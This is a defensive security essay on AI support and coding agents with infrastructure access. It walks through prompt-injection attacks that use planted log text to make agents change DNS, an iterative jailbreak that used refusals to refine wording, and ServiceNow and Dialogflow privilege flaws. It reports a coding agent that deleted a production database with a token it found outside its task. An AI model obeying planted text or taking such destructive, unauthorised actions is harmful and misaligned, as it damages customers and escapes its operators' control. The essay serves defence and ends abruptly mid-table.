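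The demonstration used Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. The agent had two connections to Cloudflare through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. One let it read Cloudflare's data, and the other let it change settings. The attack needed both, because the agent could not have read the planted text without the first connection or changed the DNS records without the second. With only the first, the text could still have led it to give the analyst bad advice.

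Tenet found the same combination in tests with Datadog and Sentry, two other services that developers use to monitor software. Planted error reports led agents to run the attacker's code. In the Sentry test, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted Seer's conclusion and carried out the fix. Adding a second model to analyse the data therefore made the attacker's text more credible, because the coding agent received it as a trusted agent's finding.

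If the hosting company's assistant reads the firewall log, limits on how many messages a customer can send won't stop such an attack, because the attacker never has to open a chat.

### How strong is Tenet's evidence?

SC Media reports that the Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying "9 times out of 10", and neither outlet gives the number of trials. If Tenet ran exactly ten and nine succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 55% to almost 100%. Even 55% is far too high for an agent that can redirect a domain.

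The figure applies to one model in one setup, and another model's rate could be very different. An operator also can't assume that a model's first refusal ends the attack. In another laboratory test, Tenet had one AI session devise an attack on a second session. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's explanation that each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, until the target carried out the attack.

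All the reported attacks took place in controlled laboratory tests, as PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes. Tenet also has a commercial reason to present the danger as widespread, so the estimates of how many companies are at risk need more caution than the account of how the attack works.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026), half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are vulnerable, and 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. The last two figures only count customers. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can change DNS, and nothing stops the agent from acting on what it reads.

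Tenet's more specific search found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Those six are 1.2% of the Fortune 500, or about 3% of the roughly 210 members that use Cloudflare. The true number of susceptible organisations could be higher, because outsiders can't see every company's internal tools, or lower, because some of the 48 may require a person to approve changes.

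Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June 2026. According to SC Media, Tenet said that whatever was fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledged they could not close the underlying weakness "at their end". This coverage includes Cloudflare's position only as Tenet described it. It is plausible that Cloudflare could not close the weakness itself, because it receives a request for a DNS change with a valid credential that allows the change, and has no direct way of knowing that a log entry prompted the request.

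Cloudflare's own security service uses agents more cautiously. Its agents analyse security alerts and give recommendations to human analysts, according to a post of 7 October 2026 that is not a reply to Tenet (Cloudflare, 2026). Conventional code gathers the evidence, and the models interpret it. Planted text might still distort a recommendation, but the attacker would also have to mislead an analyst.

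Tenet's advice includes blocking an agent's outbound network access by default and having a person approve every command. Blocking outbound access would stop an agent from downloading the attacker's code, as in the Datadog test, but it probably would not have prevented the DNS change, because that change went to Cloudflare, which the agent had to reach to do its job. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes outside security practitioners whose advice fits the Cloudflare case better. They recommend giving agents that read logs read-only access, with no access to DNS or login systems, and having a person approve any change to DNS.

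One of them, Jeff Brown, also warns that if an agent acts with an employee's credential, the company may be unable to show in a later investigation whether the employee or the agent made the change.

### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for internal services such as ordering equipment and reporting faults. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, originally guided users through fixed procedures. ServiceNow later added AI agents under the name Now Assist, and let outside programs reach the agents through the chatbot's existing interface.

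Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could use this interface to take control of an organisation's ServiceNow system. The outsider needed only an administrator's email address, not an account. AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and gave patches to customers who run their own. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 12 January 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026).

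The attack began with two ordinary security mistakes. Outside programs had to present a secret to use the interface, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The interface then identified the user by email address, without requiring a password or second factor. Anyone who had the secret could therefore pose as any user whose email address they knew.

AppOmni considers these mistakes fairly minor by themselves. An impostor could have messaged human support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps to ask for an account, but would not have received the staff's replies. The staff might also have become suspicious.

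The AI agents made the mistakes far more serious. ServiceNow had supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any table of the system's database, including those that hold user accounts and users' roles. In his test, Costello had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the normal reset procedure and logged in. This worked as long as the agent was active, even though people had commonly believed that an agent could run only after someone had deployed it to a chat channel.

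The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the same conversation, where the system took the attacker for the administrator. Although the attacker could not see the question, because replies went to an address he did not control, he knew it would come and could send his approval anyway. The confirmation step would have caught an honest administrator's mistake, but it did not protect against an impostor, because whoever made the request also approved it.

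In this attack, the agent received an instruction to create an account that appeared to come from an administrator. Administrators are allowed to create accounts, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense. Training the model to ignore instructions from strangers would not have helped, because the platform had identified the attacker as someone the model should obey.

Costello also explains why stricter login rules would not have solved the problem. An organisation might require everyone to log in through its central identity service to make the attacker's new account useless. But an agent with such broad powers could also change the login settings or create another way in. Other security controls would likewise offer little protection if the agent had the authority to switch them off.

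ServiceNow replaced the shared secrets and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents, so it recommends requiring a second factor before the interface links anyone to an account. It also recommends reviewing agents before deployment and disabling unused ones. ServiceNow's management tools flag agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

The Hacker News reports that there is no evidence anyone used the flaw in a real attack. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that concerns excess authority rather than the language model. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a judgement to treat with some caution because the company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the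 two products involved. Like Tenet's 42%, this figure counts users, but it is a better indication of exposure because the weak settings came with the product, though only in certain versions.

### Which check was missing?

In all three cases, an outsider could influence a change they had no right to make. The table compares how that happened. Where reports of the Instagram case disagree, it uses Meta's explanation.

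| | Instagram account recovery | Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the text | A stranger in a support chat | A stranger whose blocked request entered a log | A stranger posing as an administrator |
| What authority the agent held | It could have reset links sent for users' accounts | It could change the domain's DNS records | It could create any record, including administrator accounts |
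| Which check was missing | Whether the email address belonged to the account | Whether an authorised person wanted the DNS change | Whether the requester was the user he claimed to be |
| Would a model immune to prompt injection have prevented it? | No | Yes | No |

The last row would change if the press account of the Instagram case were right. An immune model might then have refused the attackers, but it would still have needed to look up which address belonged to the account.

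Only the Instagram tool was a support chat open to the public. The agent in Tenet's test served a company's own analysts, and Costello reached ServiceNow's agents through an interface meant for other software. An operator that checked only its public chatbot would have missed the risks in these two cases.

These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because companies rarely disclose failures unless forced to. They do help assess the hosting company's assistant. The company could identify who is asking from the customer's login, but the firewall tool never uses that information. If the assistant also reads the firewall log, it has the same combination of access that Tenet exploited.

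## Why is a firewall more dangerous to expose than other tools?

Meta's support tool exposed one account with each reset link it sent. A single firewall rule can expose many systems at once, and it stays in place after the chat ends. It applies to every later connection it matches, including connections from people who never contacted the assistant. A tool that can change firewall rules may also let a stranger affect other tenants, hide what he has done, or reach an interface that operators normally keep away from customers. The severity of each risk depends on how the hosting company has built its system.

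### A rule outlasts the conversation

If a stranger gets the assistant to open a remote administration port to every address, other attackers may soon find it even if the stranger never uses it, because automated scanners constantly search the internet for reachable services. The port stays open until somebody removes the rule.

To break in through an open port, an attacker still needs a flaw in the server behind it or a password he can guess, and a well-maintained server may have neither. But among 40,000 customer sites, some will almost certainly be running old software, which is one reason to have a firewall. A tool that could delete websites might be just as dangerous, because a bad firewall rule is easier to undo than a deleted website. Removing the rule, however, doesn't remove an intruder who got in while it was active.

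The access that later attackers gain depends on how broad the rule is and where it sits in the list. Suppose the company's firewall has five rules and applies the first one that matches. Port 22 is for remote administration and port 443 is for encrypted web traffic.

| Position | Action | Source | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | 203.0.113.7/32 | The customer's site | All |
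| 2 | Deny | 198.51.100.0/24 | All sites | All |
| 3 | Allow | 192.0.2.0/24 | All sites | 22 |
| 4 | Allow | All | All sites | 443 |
| 5 | Deny | All | All sites | All |

Rule 1 is the block the customer wants removed. Rule 2 blocks a range of addresses that has sent attacks, rule 3 lets the company's staff administer the servers, and rule 4 lets the public visit the websites. Rule 5 rejects all other traffic.

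Deleting rule 1 would solve the customer's problem. The assistant instead adds a rule at position 1 that allows his address to reach all sites on all ports. The source in that rule could take any of these forms:

```
203.0.113.7/32                1 address
203.0.113.7/16           65,536 addresses
203.0.113.7/0     4,294,967,296 addresses
```

The number after the slash is how many of the address's 32 bits must match. With /32, all of them must match, so the rule covers one address. With /16, the other 16 bits can take any value, which gives 2^16, or 65,536, addresses. With /0, no bits have to match, and the rule covers every IPv4 address. Some firewalls reject the /16 and /0 forms because the address has digits beyond the matching part, but others accept them and ignore those digits.

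With /32, the customer can visit his site again, but he can also reach port 22 on all 40,000 sites, which rule 5 used to prevent. A /16 lets 65,535 other addresses do the same, though rule 2 still blocks the attacking range because it lies outside this /16. With /0, the new rule matches every connection before the five old rules can, so they have no effect.

The rule's position matters as much as its source. At the bottom of the list, the /0 rule would do nothing, because rule 5 already denies all traffic that reaches it. Just above rule 5, the /0 rule would open every port to most of the internet, though rule 2 would still apply. It wouldn't help the customer, because rule 1 would still block him from his own site.

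A rule meant to override a block has to go above it. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes adding new rules at the top as the default and common practice for access lists. This ensures that a new rule takes effect, but it also gives any mistake in that rule priority over every rule below.

People find such conflicts hard to spot too. A university network operator told Ding and colleagues that its staff add rules first and fix conflicts when users report them. This catches rules that block too much, but it may miss rules that allow too much, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave.

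### How far one change can spread

The new rule puts all tenants at risk because they share one list. If each tenant had its own list that applied only to its own traffic, even the /0 rule would expose just one tenant. But a shared platform usually also has settings that affect everyone, and a small change to one of them can have a very large effect.

In Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, people made the change. According to the post-mortem Cloudflare (2025) published that day, engineers were trying to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's web application firewall holds the body of each request in memory to inspect it, and the engineers began gradually raising the size of this buffer from 128 KB to 1 MB.

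During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customer traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's proxy software, turning off the tool triggered a bug. The software correctly skipped the test rules, but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist, and returned an error instead of the customer's website. The outage hit sites that used both the older software and Cloudflare's managed set of firewall rules. Those sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

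The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers restored all traffic by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. The engineers followed an established procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type.

The case shows that a firewall change can look harmless to experts and still cause an outage, and that the change's reach depends on the system that distributes it. The hosting company needs to know whether its assistant's edits go to every site at once. No attacker or language model caused the outage, and the case can't show how often firewall changes go wrong, since most rule changes don't trigger a hidden bug.

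Cloudflare's engineers learned of the problem within minutes because websites were returning errors. A rule that let in too much traffic would cause no such errors. Cloudflare also plans to change its software so that, if a configuration file is corrupt, it returns to a known good state or lets traffic through without scoring it, rather than dropping requests. This should keep more websites online, but when traffic passes unscored, a bad configuration could weaken protection without a visible outage.

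### Turning off the record

Many firewalls let an administrator choose whether each rule logs the traffic it matches. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) describes a prototype in which a model turns an administrator's request into a structured firewall rule, with fields that include source, destination and logging. If a customer-facing assistant could fill in every field, a stranger could ask it for a rule that admits his traffic without logging it.

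He might still be noticed, because the firewall may keep a separate history of configuration changes and the chat software may log the tool call. The company can also keep copies of logs elsewhere. The US National Security Agency's advisory on attacks against Cisco networking equipment, *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), recommends forwarding logs to a remote server.

A remote copy of the log protects the entries that the firewall has already sent, but it can't contain events that the firewall never logged. If someone turned off all logging, the company could notice that entries had stopped arriving. If someone turned off logging for just one rule, the change would be harder to detect, because entries about other traffic would keep arriving. The company can avoid this risk by not letting the assistant change any logging settings.

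### Customers and the management interface

Security agencies advise operators to keep management interfaces apart from ordinary traffic. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) explains that a separate path keeps malicious traffic and compromised user devices from disrupting or taking over network equipment. The path can be a virtual tunnel over shared cables or a physically separate network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends physical separation in joint guidance with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

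The CISA directive *BOD 23-02* requires US federal civilian agencies to protect firewalls, routers and several other kinds of device whose management interfaces are reachable from the public internet. Within 14 days of finding such an interface, an agency must either take it off the internet or, as CISA prefers, put a separate system called a policy enforcement point in front of it to control access.

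The hosting company could isolate its management network and still lose much of the benefit. Suppose only the company's own servers can reach the firewall's management interface, and one of those servers runs the assistant's tools. A customer's request to the assistant can then reach the interface as a tool call made with the company's credential, even though the customer can't send packets there directly.

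A reasonable objection to this argument is that cloud customers change their firewall settings every day through websites and programming interfaces on the public internet, which the directive exempts. Web hosts also offer control panels that let customers block an address. If every connection between customers and management were unacceptable, these services would be unacceptable too.

Cloud interfaces and control panels that let customers adjust a firewall are acceptable because of the code between the customer and the firewall. A well-designed cloud interface checks which customer is making the request and lets them change only their own resources. A control panel can do the same, and its form has fixed fields. This code is similar to the enforcement point that CISA prefers. The hosting company has only a model between the customer and the firewall, and a model can't reliably enforce a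 boundary. The guidance on separation is therefore a good argument against the company's present design, but not against every service that lets customers adjust a firewall.

### What an attacker gains from each kind of change

An assistant that can edit any firewall rule can make several kinds of change, and a DNS tool adds another. These changes help an attacker in different ways.

| Change | What the attacker gains | What limits the damage |
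|---|---|---|
| Allow an address | Access to servers or ports that the firewall had closed | He still needs a password or a flaw in the server |
| Block an address | An outage for a competitor, a business partner or the company's staff | The people he blocks are likely to complain |
| Reorder the rules | Old protections stop working, or everyone loses access | The list must already contain a suitable rule |
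| Disable logging | More time before anyone notices another attack | It gives no access by itself, and other logs may exist |
| Redirect DNS | Control over where visitors and email go | Browsers may warn visitors about the false site |

Reordering rules is easy to overlook because it doesn't add or delete any, so a reviewer who looked only for new rules would miss it. In the five-rule list, moving rule 4 to the top would let the attacking range back into every website, and moving rule 5 to the top would take all 40,000 sites offline and lock out the staff.

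A DNS change bypasses the firewall completely, as in Tenet's demonstration. Visitors' browsers will show a warning if the attacker's server lacks a valid certificate, which proves a site's identity. But the attacker may be able to get one, because certificate issuers often accept control of a domain's DNS as proof of ownership. If he also redirects the company's email, he can receive password-reset links from other services. The damage can continue after the company corrects the record, because other computers keep copies of DNS answers for a period set in the record.

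Standard permissions may not distinguish between these changes. Palo Alto Networks' *Host Firewall* documentation, which covers firewalls on individual computers, lists three levels of access: none, view, and view and edit. The highest level lets a user create, edit, delete and enable groups of rules. An operator could not use any of these levels to limit an agent to adding blocks.

### Why a block-only tool is also unsafe

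Even a tool that can only block addresses can let an outsider cut off someone else, although it seems much safer because it never opens anything.

Operators already know this problem from intrusion-prevention systems, which automatically block addresses that appear to be attacking. Network Computing, a trade publication, describes how an attacker could send such a system several thousand packets with forged source addresses belonging to AOL, an internet provider. The system might then block innocent AOL customers. Forging works because the sender writes the source address on each packet, and some kinds of packet can trigger the system without the attacker needing a reply.

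Someone tried a similar trick in October 2024 against Tor, a network of mostly volunteer-run relays that helps people use the internet anonymously. According to the Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network*, the attacker sent forged connection requests that made relays appear to be scanning other computers for open ports. The forged requests led to automated abuse complaints to the relays' hosting companies, including OVH and Hetzner. The Tor Project thinks the attacker wanted to get the relays onto blocklists.

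The Tor Project reported that the attack took only a few relays offline temporarily and that users noticed no effect. The attack relied on complaints to hosting companies rather than a firewall that blocked addresses automatically, so people may have had time to recognise the complaints as false.

With a support assistant, the attacker can type someone else's address and claim that it is attacking his site, without forging any packets. If the block applies to the whole platform, he could name the address of a payment service that many tenants use. He could also name 192.0.2.0/24, the range the company's staff use, to lock out the people who would undo the change. Many people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address, so a block aimed at one of them can affect them all.

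The risk is much smaller if the tool can block addresses only from reaching the requesting customer's own site. A malicious customer would then mostly harm himself, although someone who stole a customer's login could still block that customer's visitors. Blocking is also safer than allowing because people blocked by mistake are likely to complain, but it still needs limits. Palo Alto Networks advises that even senior security analysts should need approval and documentation when they block malicious addresses in an emergency.

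Making a filter stricter for everyone can also shut out legitimate visitors. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) describes the company's attempt to raise the inspection limit to 1 MB on all plans. The firewall wrongly flagged many more legitimate requests, which affected customers' traffic, so Cloudflare returned the paid plans to 8 KB or 128 KB and kept the 1 MB limit only on free plans. A lower limit causes fewer false alarms but leaves more of a large request uninspected.

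### How often models make mistakes without an attacker

Models also produce wrong configurations when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken networks. The configurations were synthetic, but the layouts were based on real networks and had 20 to 754 devices. Each network had one to eight faults, drawn from 27 types. One type was a deny-all rule at the top of an access list, which stopped the permissions below it from working.

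Each model received the network layout, the faulty configuration and a list of what no longer worked. It had to diagnose the problem and supply edits. Software then simulated the edited network and checked, for example, which parts could reach each other and whether those meant to be isolated still were. A repair counted as fully successful only if it fixed everything and broke nothing else.

The best model, GPT-5.2, managed this in 25.5% of cases, followed by Claude 4.5 Opus with 24.3%. Many repairs were partly right, and GPT-5.2's average score for restoring broken functions was 57.8%. But repairs also caused new faults. Of the requirements that were broken before or after the repair, GPT-5.2 itself broke 8.6% on average. Claude 4.5 Opus broke 3.5%, although it also fixed less.

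The tasks were difficult because the average configuration had about 16,000 lines and the faults changed only 0.44% of them. The models could not test their edits and had one attempt, apart from a retry if the software couldn't read their answer. Developers have also released stronger models since. For these reasons, the hosting company should not expect its assistant to fail three times out of four when it unblocks an address. A repair can solve the reported problem and break something else, which is the more relevant finding.

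*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap between correct and safe results in tests of agents that could work through a problem in several steps. Some agents reached the right answer but violated safety constraints on the way, while others avoided harm but failed to fix the problem. Average performance on large, realistic tasks was only 13% to 38%, but the agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old models.

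Models do much better on narrower tasks. Ding and colleagues built a system that translates an operator's request into access-list rules and gives the model the addresses it needs. Using GPT-4o, the system interpreted 98.5% of requests correctly for a campus network and 90% for a larger cloud network before human feedback. With at most three rounds of corrections from operators, it interpreted all of them correctly.

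The prototype by Taghiyev and Aslanbayli passed about 85% of its handmade tests. That figure may understate the prototype's accuracy, because a test passed only if the output exactly matched the expected text. Most of the failures came from ambiguous requests or unusual cases in the firewall's command language. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) found that the free version of ChatGPT produced fully working configurations for simple routing tasks on its first response, and Gemini did almost as well. But that study did not test access lists or firewalls, where a configuration can allow all the traffic it should and also allow traffic it should block.

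Such errors are also common when models write the rules that determine what users may do inside an application. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing these rules directly left out the necessary condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status. In one typical error, a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" gave every nurse access, the same kind of mistake as the hosting assistant's rule for "all" sites.

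Asking a model to check a new rule against the existing ones doesn't reliably catch the problem either. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested this on 2,224 artificial examples, 437 of which contained a conflict. It assumed that the person making the request was honest but didn't know all the existing rules. Models missed 35% to 48% of the conflicts according to the paper's summary, and 32% to 58% according to its detailed results. These were mostly small or older models, but a conventional statistical classifier missed only 6% on the same task, with some false alarms.

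When a rule blocked a whole group, such as student dormitories, the models often approved a request to allow one of its computers because they didn't know that the computer belonged to the group. When Zhang, Hu and Gu made a model look up such facts before deciding, the share of missed conflicts fell by more than 30 percentage points. The hosting assistant could make the same mistake if the customer's address fell within a range that the company had blocked for a good reason.

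Even a low error rate matters when an agent makes many changes. If the assistant handled 200 requests a day and got 98.5% of them right, it would still write roughly three wrong rules a day. In the system that achieved that rate, operators reviewed the output, but the hosting company's firewall applies each rule immediately.

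## Whose permissions should the agent act with?

The firewall's management interface checks only the credential sent with a request, so the choice of credential determines how much harm a wrong tool call can do. The hosting company could give the assistant its own account, the permissions of the customer in the chat, or a credential that software issues for a single task.

### Three ways to unblock an address

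A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The hosting company's assistant now uses one with a standing credential that can edit any rule, so a manipulated model can change any tenant's protection.

Companies choose this design because it is simple and because the agent can work when no customer is logged in. A service account can also have limited permissions. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends starting with no permissions, adding only those each task needs, and setting a ceiling that stays in force even if somebody later loosens the account's policies. But one account that serves every support chat needs access to every site a customer might ask about. Even if the company restricts it to unblocking addresses, it can still do that for all 40,000 tenants.

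If the agent acts with the logged-in customer's permissions, it can reach only that customer's sites. The chat software passes proof of the customer's login to the tool, and the management interface checks whether that customer may change the requested rule. If the customer names another tenant's site, the request fails, whatever the model wrote. Direct prompt injection also becomes nearly pointless, since a customer who tricks the assistant can do only what the company's control panel already allows.

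The remaining danger comes from other people. Text that a stranger planted in a log could lead the model to open port 22 on an honest customer's site, or to change the customer's DNS records if their login covers those too. Anyone who steals the login gets the same powers. The arrangement is also less safe when the user has broad permissions, because an assistant used by a firewall administrator acts with an administrator's permissions.

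A credential for one task is narrower still. After the customer logs in, ordinary code looks up his site and requests a credential that expires in 15 minutes and only allows removing the block on 203.0.113.7 for that site. A manipulated model can still fail to use the credential or tell the customer something untrue, but it can't open a port.

This works only if the model doesn't choose the task. If the model can request any credential, an attacker will get it to request one with more permissions. So the company's code has to determine the site from the login and offer a short list of actions.

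The table shows what the firewall would do with four tool calls that a manipulated model might make after the customer's request.

| Tool call | Company's service account | Customer's permissions | Credential for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unblock 203.0.113.7 on the customer's site | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Open port 22 on the customer's site | Accepts | Accepts, if the control panel allows it | Refuses |
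| Remove a block that protects another tenant | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Move the deny-all rule to the top of the list | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

All three arrangements accept the call in the top row, even if the firewall had a good reason for the block.

Short-lived task credentials protect mainly against theft. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents, after which a token leaked into a log file no longer works. Short sessions help much less against a manipulated model, which can misuse a valid credential within a few seconds.

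### How a customer's authority reaches the firewall

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act for a person without knowing that person's password. The person logs in at an authorization server and approves what the program may do, and the server issues the program an access token. The token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of action, such as "files:read".

MCP, the standard through which Tenet's test agent reached Cloudflare, builds on OAuth. Its current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, 28 July revision), tell a client, here the agent's software, to request only the scopes it needs. If a token lacks the scope for an operation, the tool server should refuse the request and name the missing scope.

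Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and these rules are only a recommendation (a "should") even for tool servers that agents reach over the web. A tool that runs as a program on the agent's machine instead takes its credentials from its environment, which can easily mean a standing credential in a settings file.

Scopes also restrict an agent less than they appear to. For example, "firewall:write" permits changes to rules without specifying whose rules. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake. It also warns against catch-all scopes such as "full-access". To guard against an attacker who guesses the identifier of someone else's stored data, it advises servers to take the user's identity from the verified token, not from anything the client supplies. The hosting company should likewise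 use the verified token to identify the customer's site.

The customer's request goes from the assistant to the tool server, and from there to the firewall's management interface. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server from forwarding the token it received. Each token is valid for only one recipient, so the firewall needs a separate one. Forwarding would let clients bypass rate limits and other checks on the tool server, and it would leave misleading identities in the logs.

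The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify where the firewall's token should come from. The easy choice is the company's standing credential, but then the company could follow MCP exactly on the first hop and still have a confused deputy on the second. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a developer's blog post from May, points out that the specification leaves this step to whoever builds the server, and mentions an open request to add explicit support.

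OAuth already has an extension for the purpose, called token exchange (RFC 8693). The tool server sends the authorization server the customer's token together with one that identifies the assistant. The authorization server checks both and issues a new token for the firewall alone. In simplified form, it might contain:

```
subject:   customer 18204
actor:     support assistant
audience:  firewall management interface
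scope:     firewall:unblock
expires:   14:15
```

The authorization server signs the token, so the management interface can detect any alteration. The interface then looks up which site belongs to customer 18204 and refuses access to anything else. Because the token names both the assistant and the customer, the firewall's log can record that the assistant made the change and for whom. If the token named only the customer, the log would not show the assistant's involvement, a problem Jeff Brown raised about agents that use employees' credentials.

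A token proves that someone logged in as the customer, perhaps many hours ago. For a change to a firewall, the company might want a fresh login with a second factor. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that MCP gives a tool server no standard way to request such a login, which it calls a deliberate choice by MCP's designers. A company that wants this check can still build it into its own login system.

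### A domain token that could delete a database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the system, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. Nine seconds later, the database was gone, along with the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

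PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails while customers arrived to collect cars. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that Railway later recovered the data.

The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and blames a set-up page that didn't make the choice obvious. He accepts that this token had more access than its job required.

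His own list supports part of Crane's complaint. It sorts Railway's ordinary tokens by how much of an account they can reach. It includes permissions for particular actions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth. A token limited to one project would have protected Crane's other projects, but it might still have been able to delete this project's database as well as manage its domains.

Crane also emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent, asked for its reasons, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model composes such an answer from the conversation so far, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The fact that the deletion happened despite the rules is better evidence, and it fits the experiments on written instructions.

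The case shows that an agent's permissions extend to any credential it can find. A company may give its agent a narrow token but leave a broad one in a file the agent can read. The hosting company's assistant has no tool for reading files, but somebody might add one, for example to let it search old support notes. The firewall credential should therefore be kept in a store that only the firewall tool's code can open. Setting tokens to expire would also help, because one left in a forgotten file would probably no longer work.

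Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already were. It also directs agents to its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. An agent using the server can still misuse a tool it is supposed to have, so Abdelwahab's claim that its fixed set of tools means it cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

### One chatbot's permission, many chatbots' conversations

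Crane's token was too broad from the start, but a narrow permission can also fail. Varonis, a security firm, found such a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer-support chatbots. *Rogue Agent*, which the firm published on 7 July 2026, explains how control of one chatbot could spread to others.

Developers can add their own Python code to a Dialogflow chatbot through a feature called Code Blocks. Google ran that code in an environment that all such chatbots in a customer's project shared. Google's permission system let a company restrict a developer to editing just one chatbot. But that developer could write a code block that replaced the file in the shared environment that ran all of those chatbots' code blocks.

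From then on, the attacker's version ran whenever a user sent a message to any of those chatbots. It could copy conversations to an outside server and make a chatbot ask users for their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original code block. The customer would see nothing unusual in the console, and Google's logs did not record the replacement.

The Hacker News describes the realistic attacker as a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. The attack was not prompt injection, and a stranger in a support chat could not have carried it out. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June.

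Varonis knows of no real attack, and Google said the same in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*. This is only moderately reassuring, because the logs would not have shown an attack. Google told Axios that customers don't need to do anything, but Varonis advises them to check past edits for suspicious ones.

Google has fixed two other flaws in Dialogflow that let a user gain permissions across a whole project. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes how a developer who could edit one chatbot's connections to outside programs could make those connections use the token of Dialogflow's own service account, which extended the developer's permissions from that chatbot to the project. Google fixed this in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, covers a flaw in how Dialogflow imported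 chatbot designs, which Google patched on 15 March 2026.

The hosting company could repeat the mistake even with narrow tokens. If one server process handles every chat and keeps all the customers' tokens in memory, a flaw in that process exposes them all. Running each chat in a separate process would help, as would a small separate service that attaches the token after the model produces its tool call.

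### Lowering the agent's privileges as it reads

A token fixes an agent's permissions before anyone knows what the agent will read. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let random correspondents use its privileged tools, so a model that reads their email shouldn't have those tools either.

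Ken Biba worked out almost the same rule for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how much damage its corruption could do and how far one can trust it. His low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. For an agent, the policy comes to two rules:

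```
after reading:        level(agent) becomes min(level(agent), level(source))
writing is allowed:   only if level(agent) ≥ level(target)
```

Suppose the hosting company assigns level 2 to its staff and the shared rule list, level 1 to a logged-in customer and the rules for his own site, and level 0 to strangers on the internet. A chat reply is also at level 0, because anyone may write one. The assistant starts at level 2.

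| What the assistant reads | Its level afterwards | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
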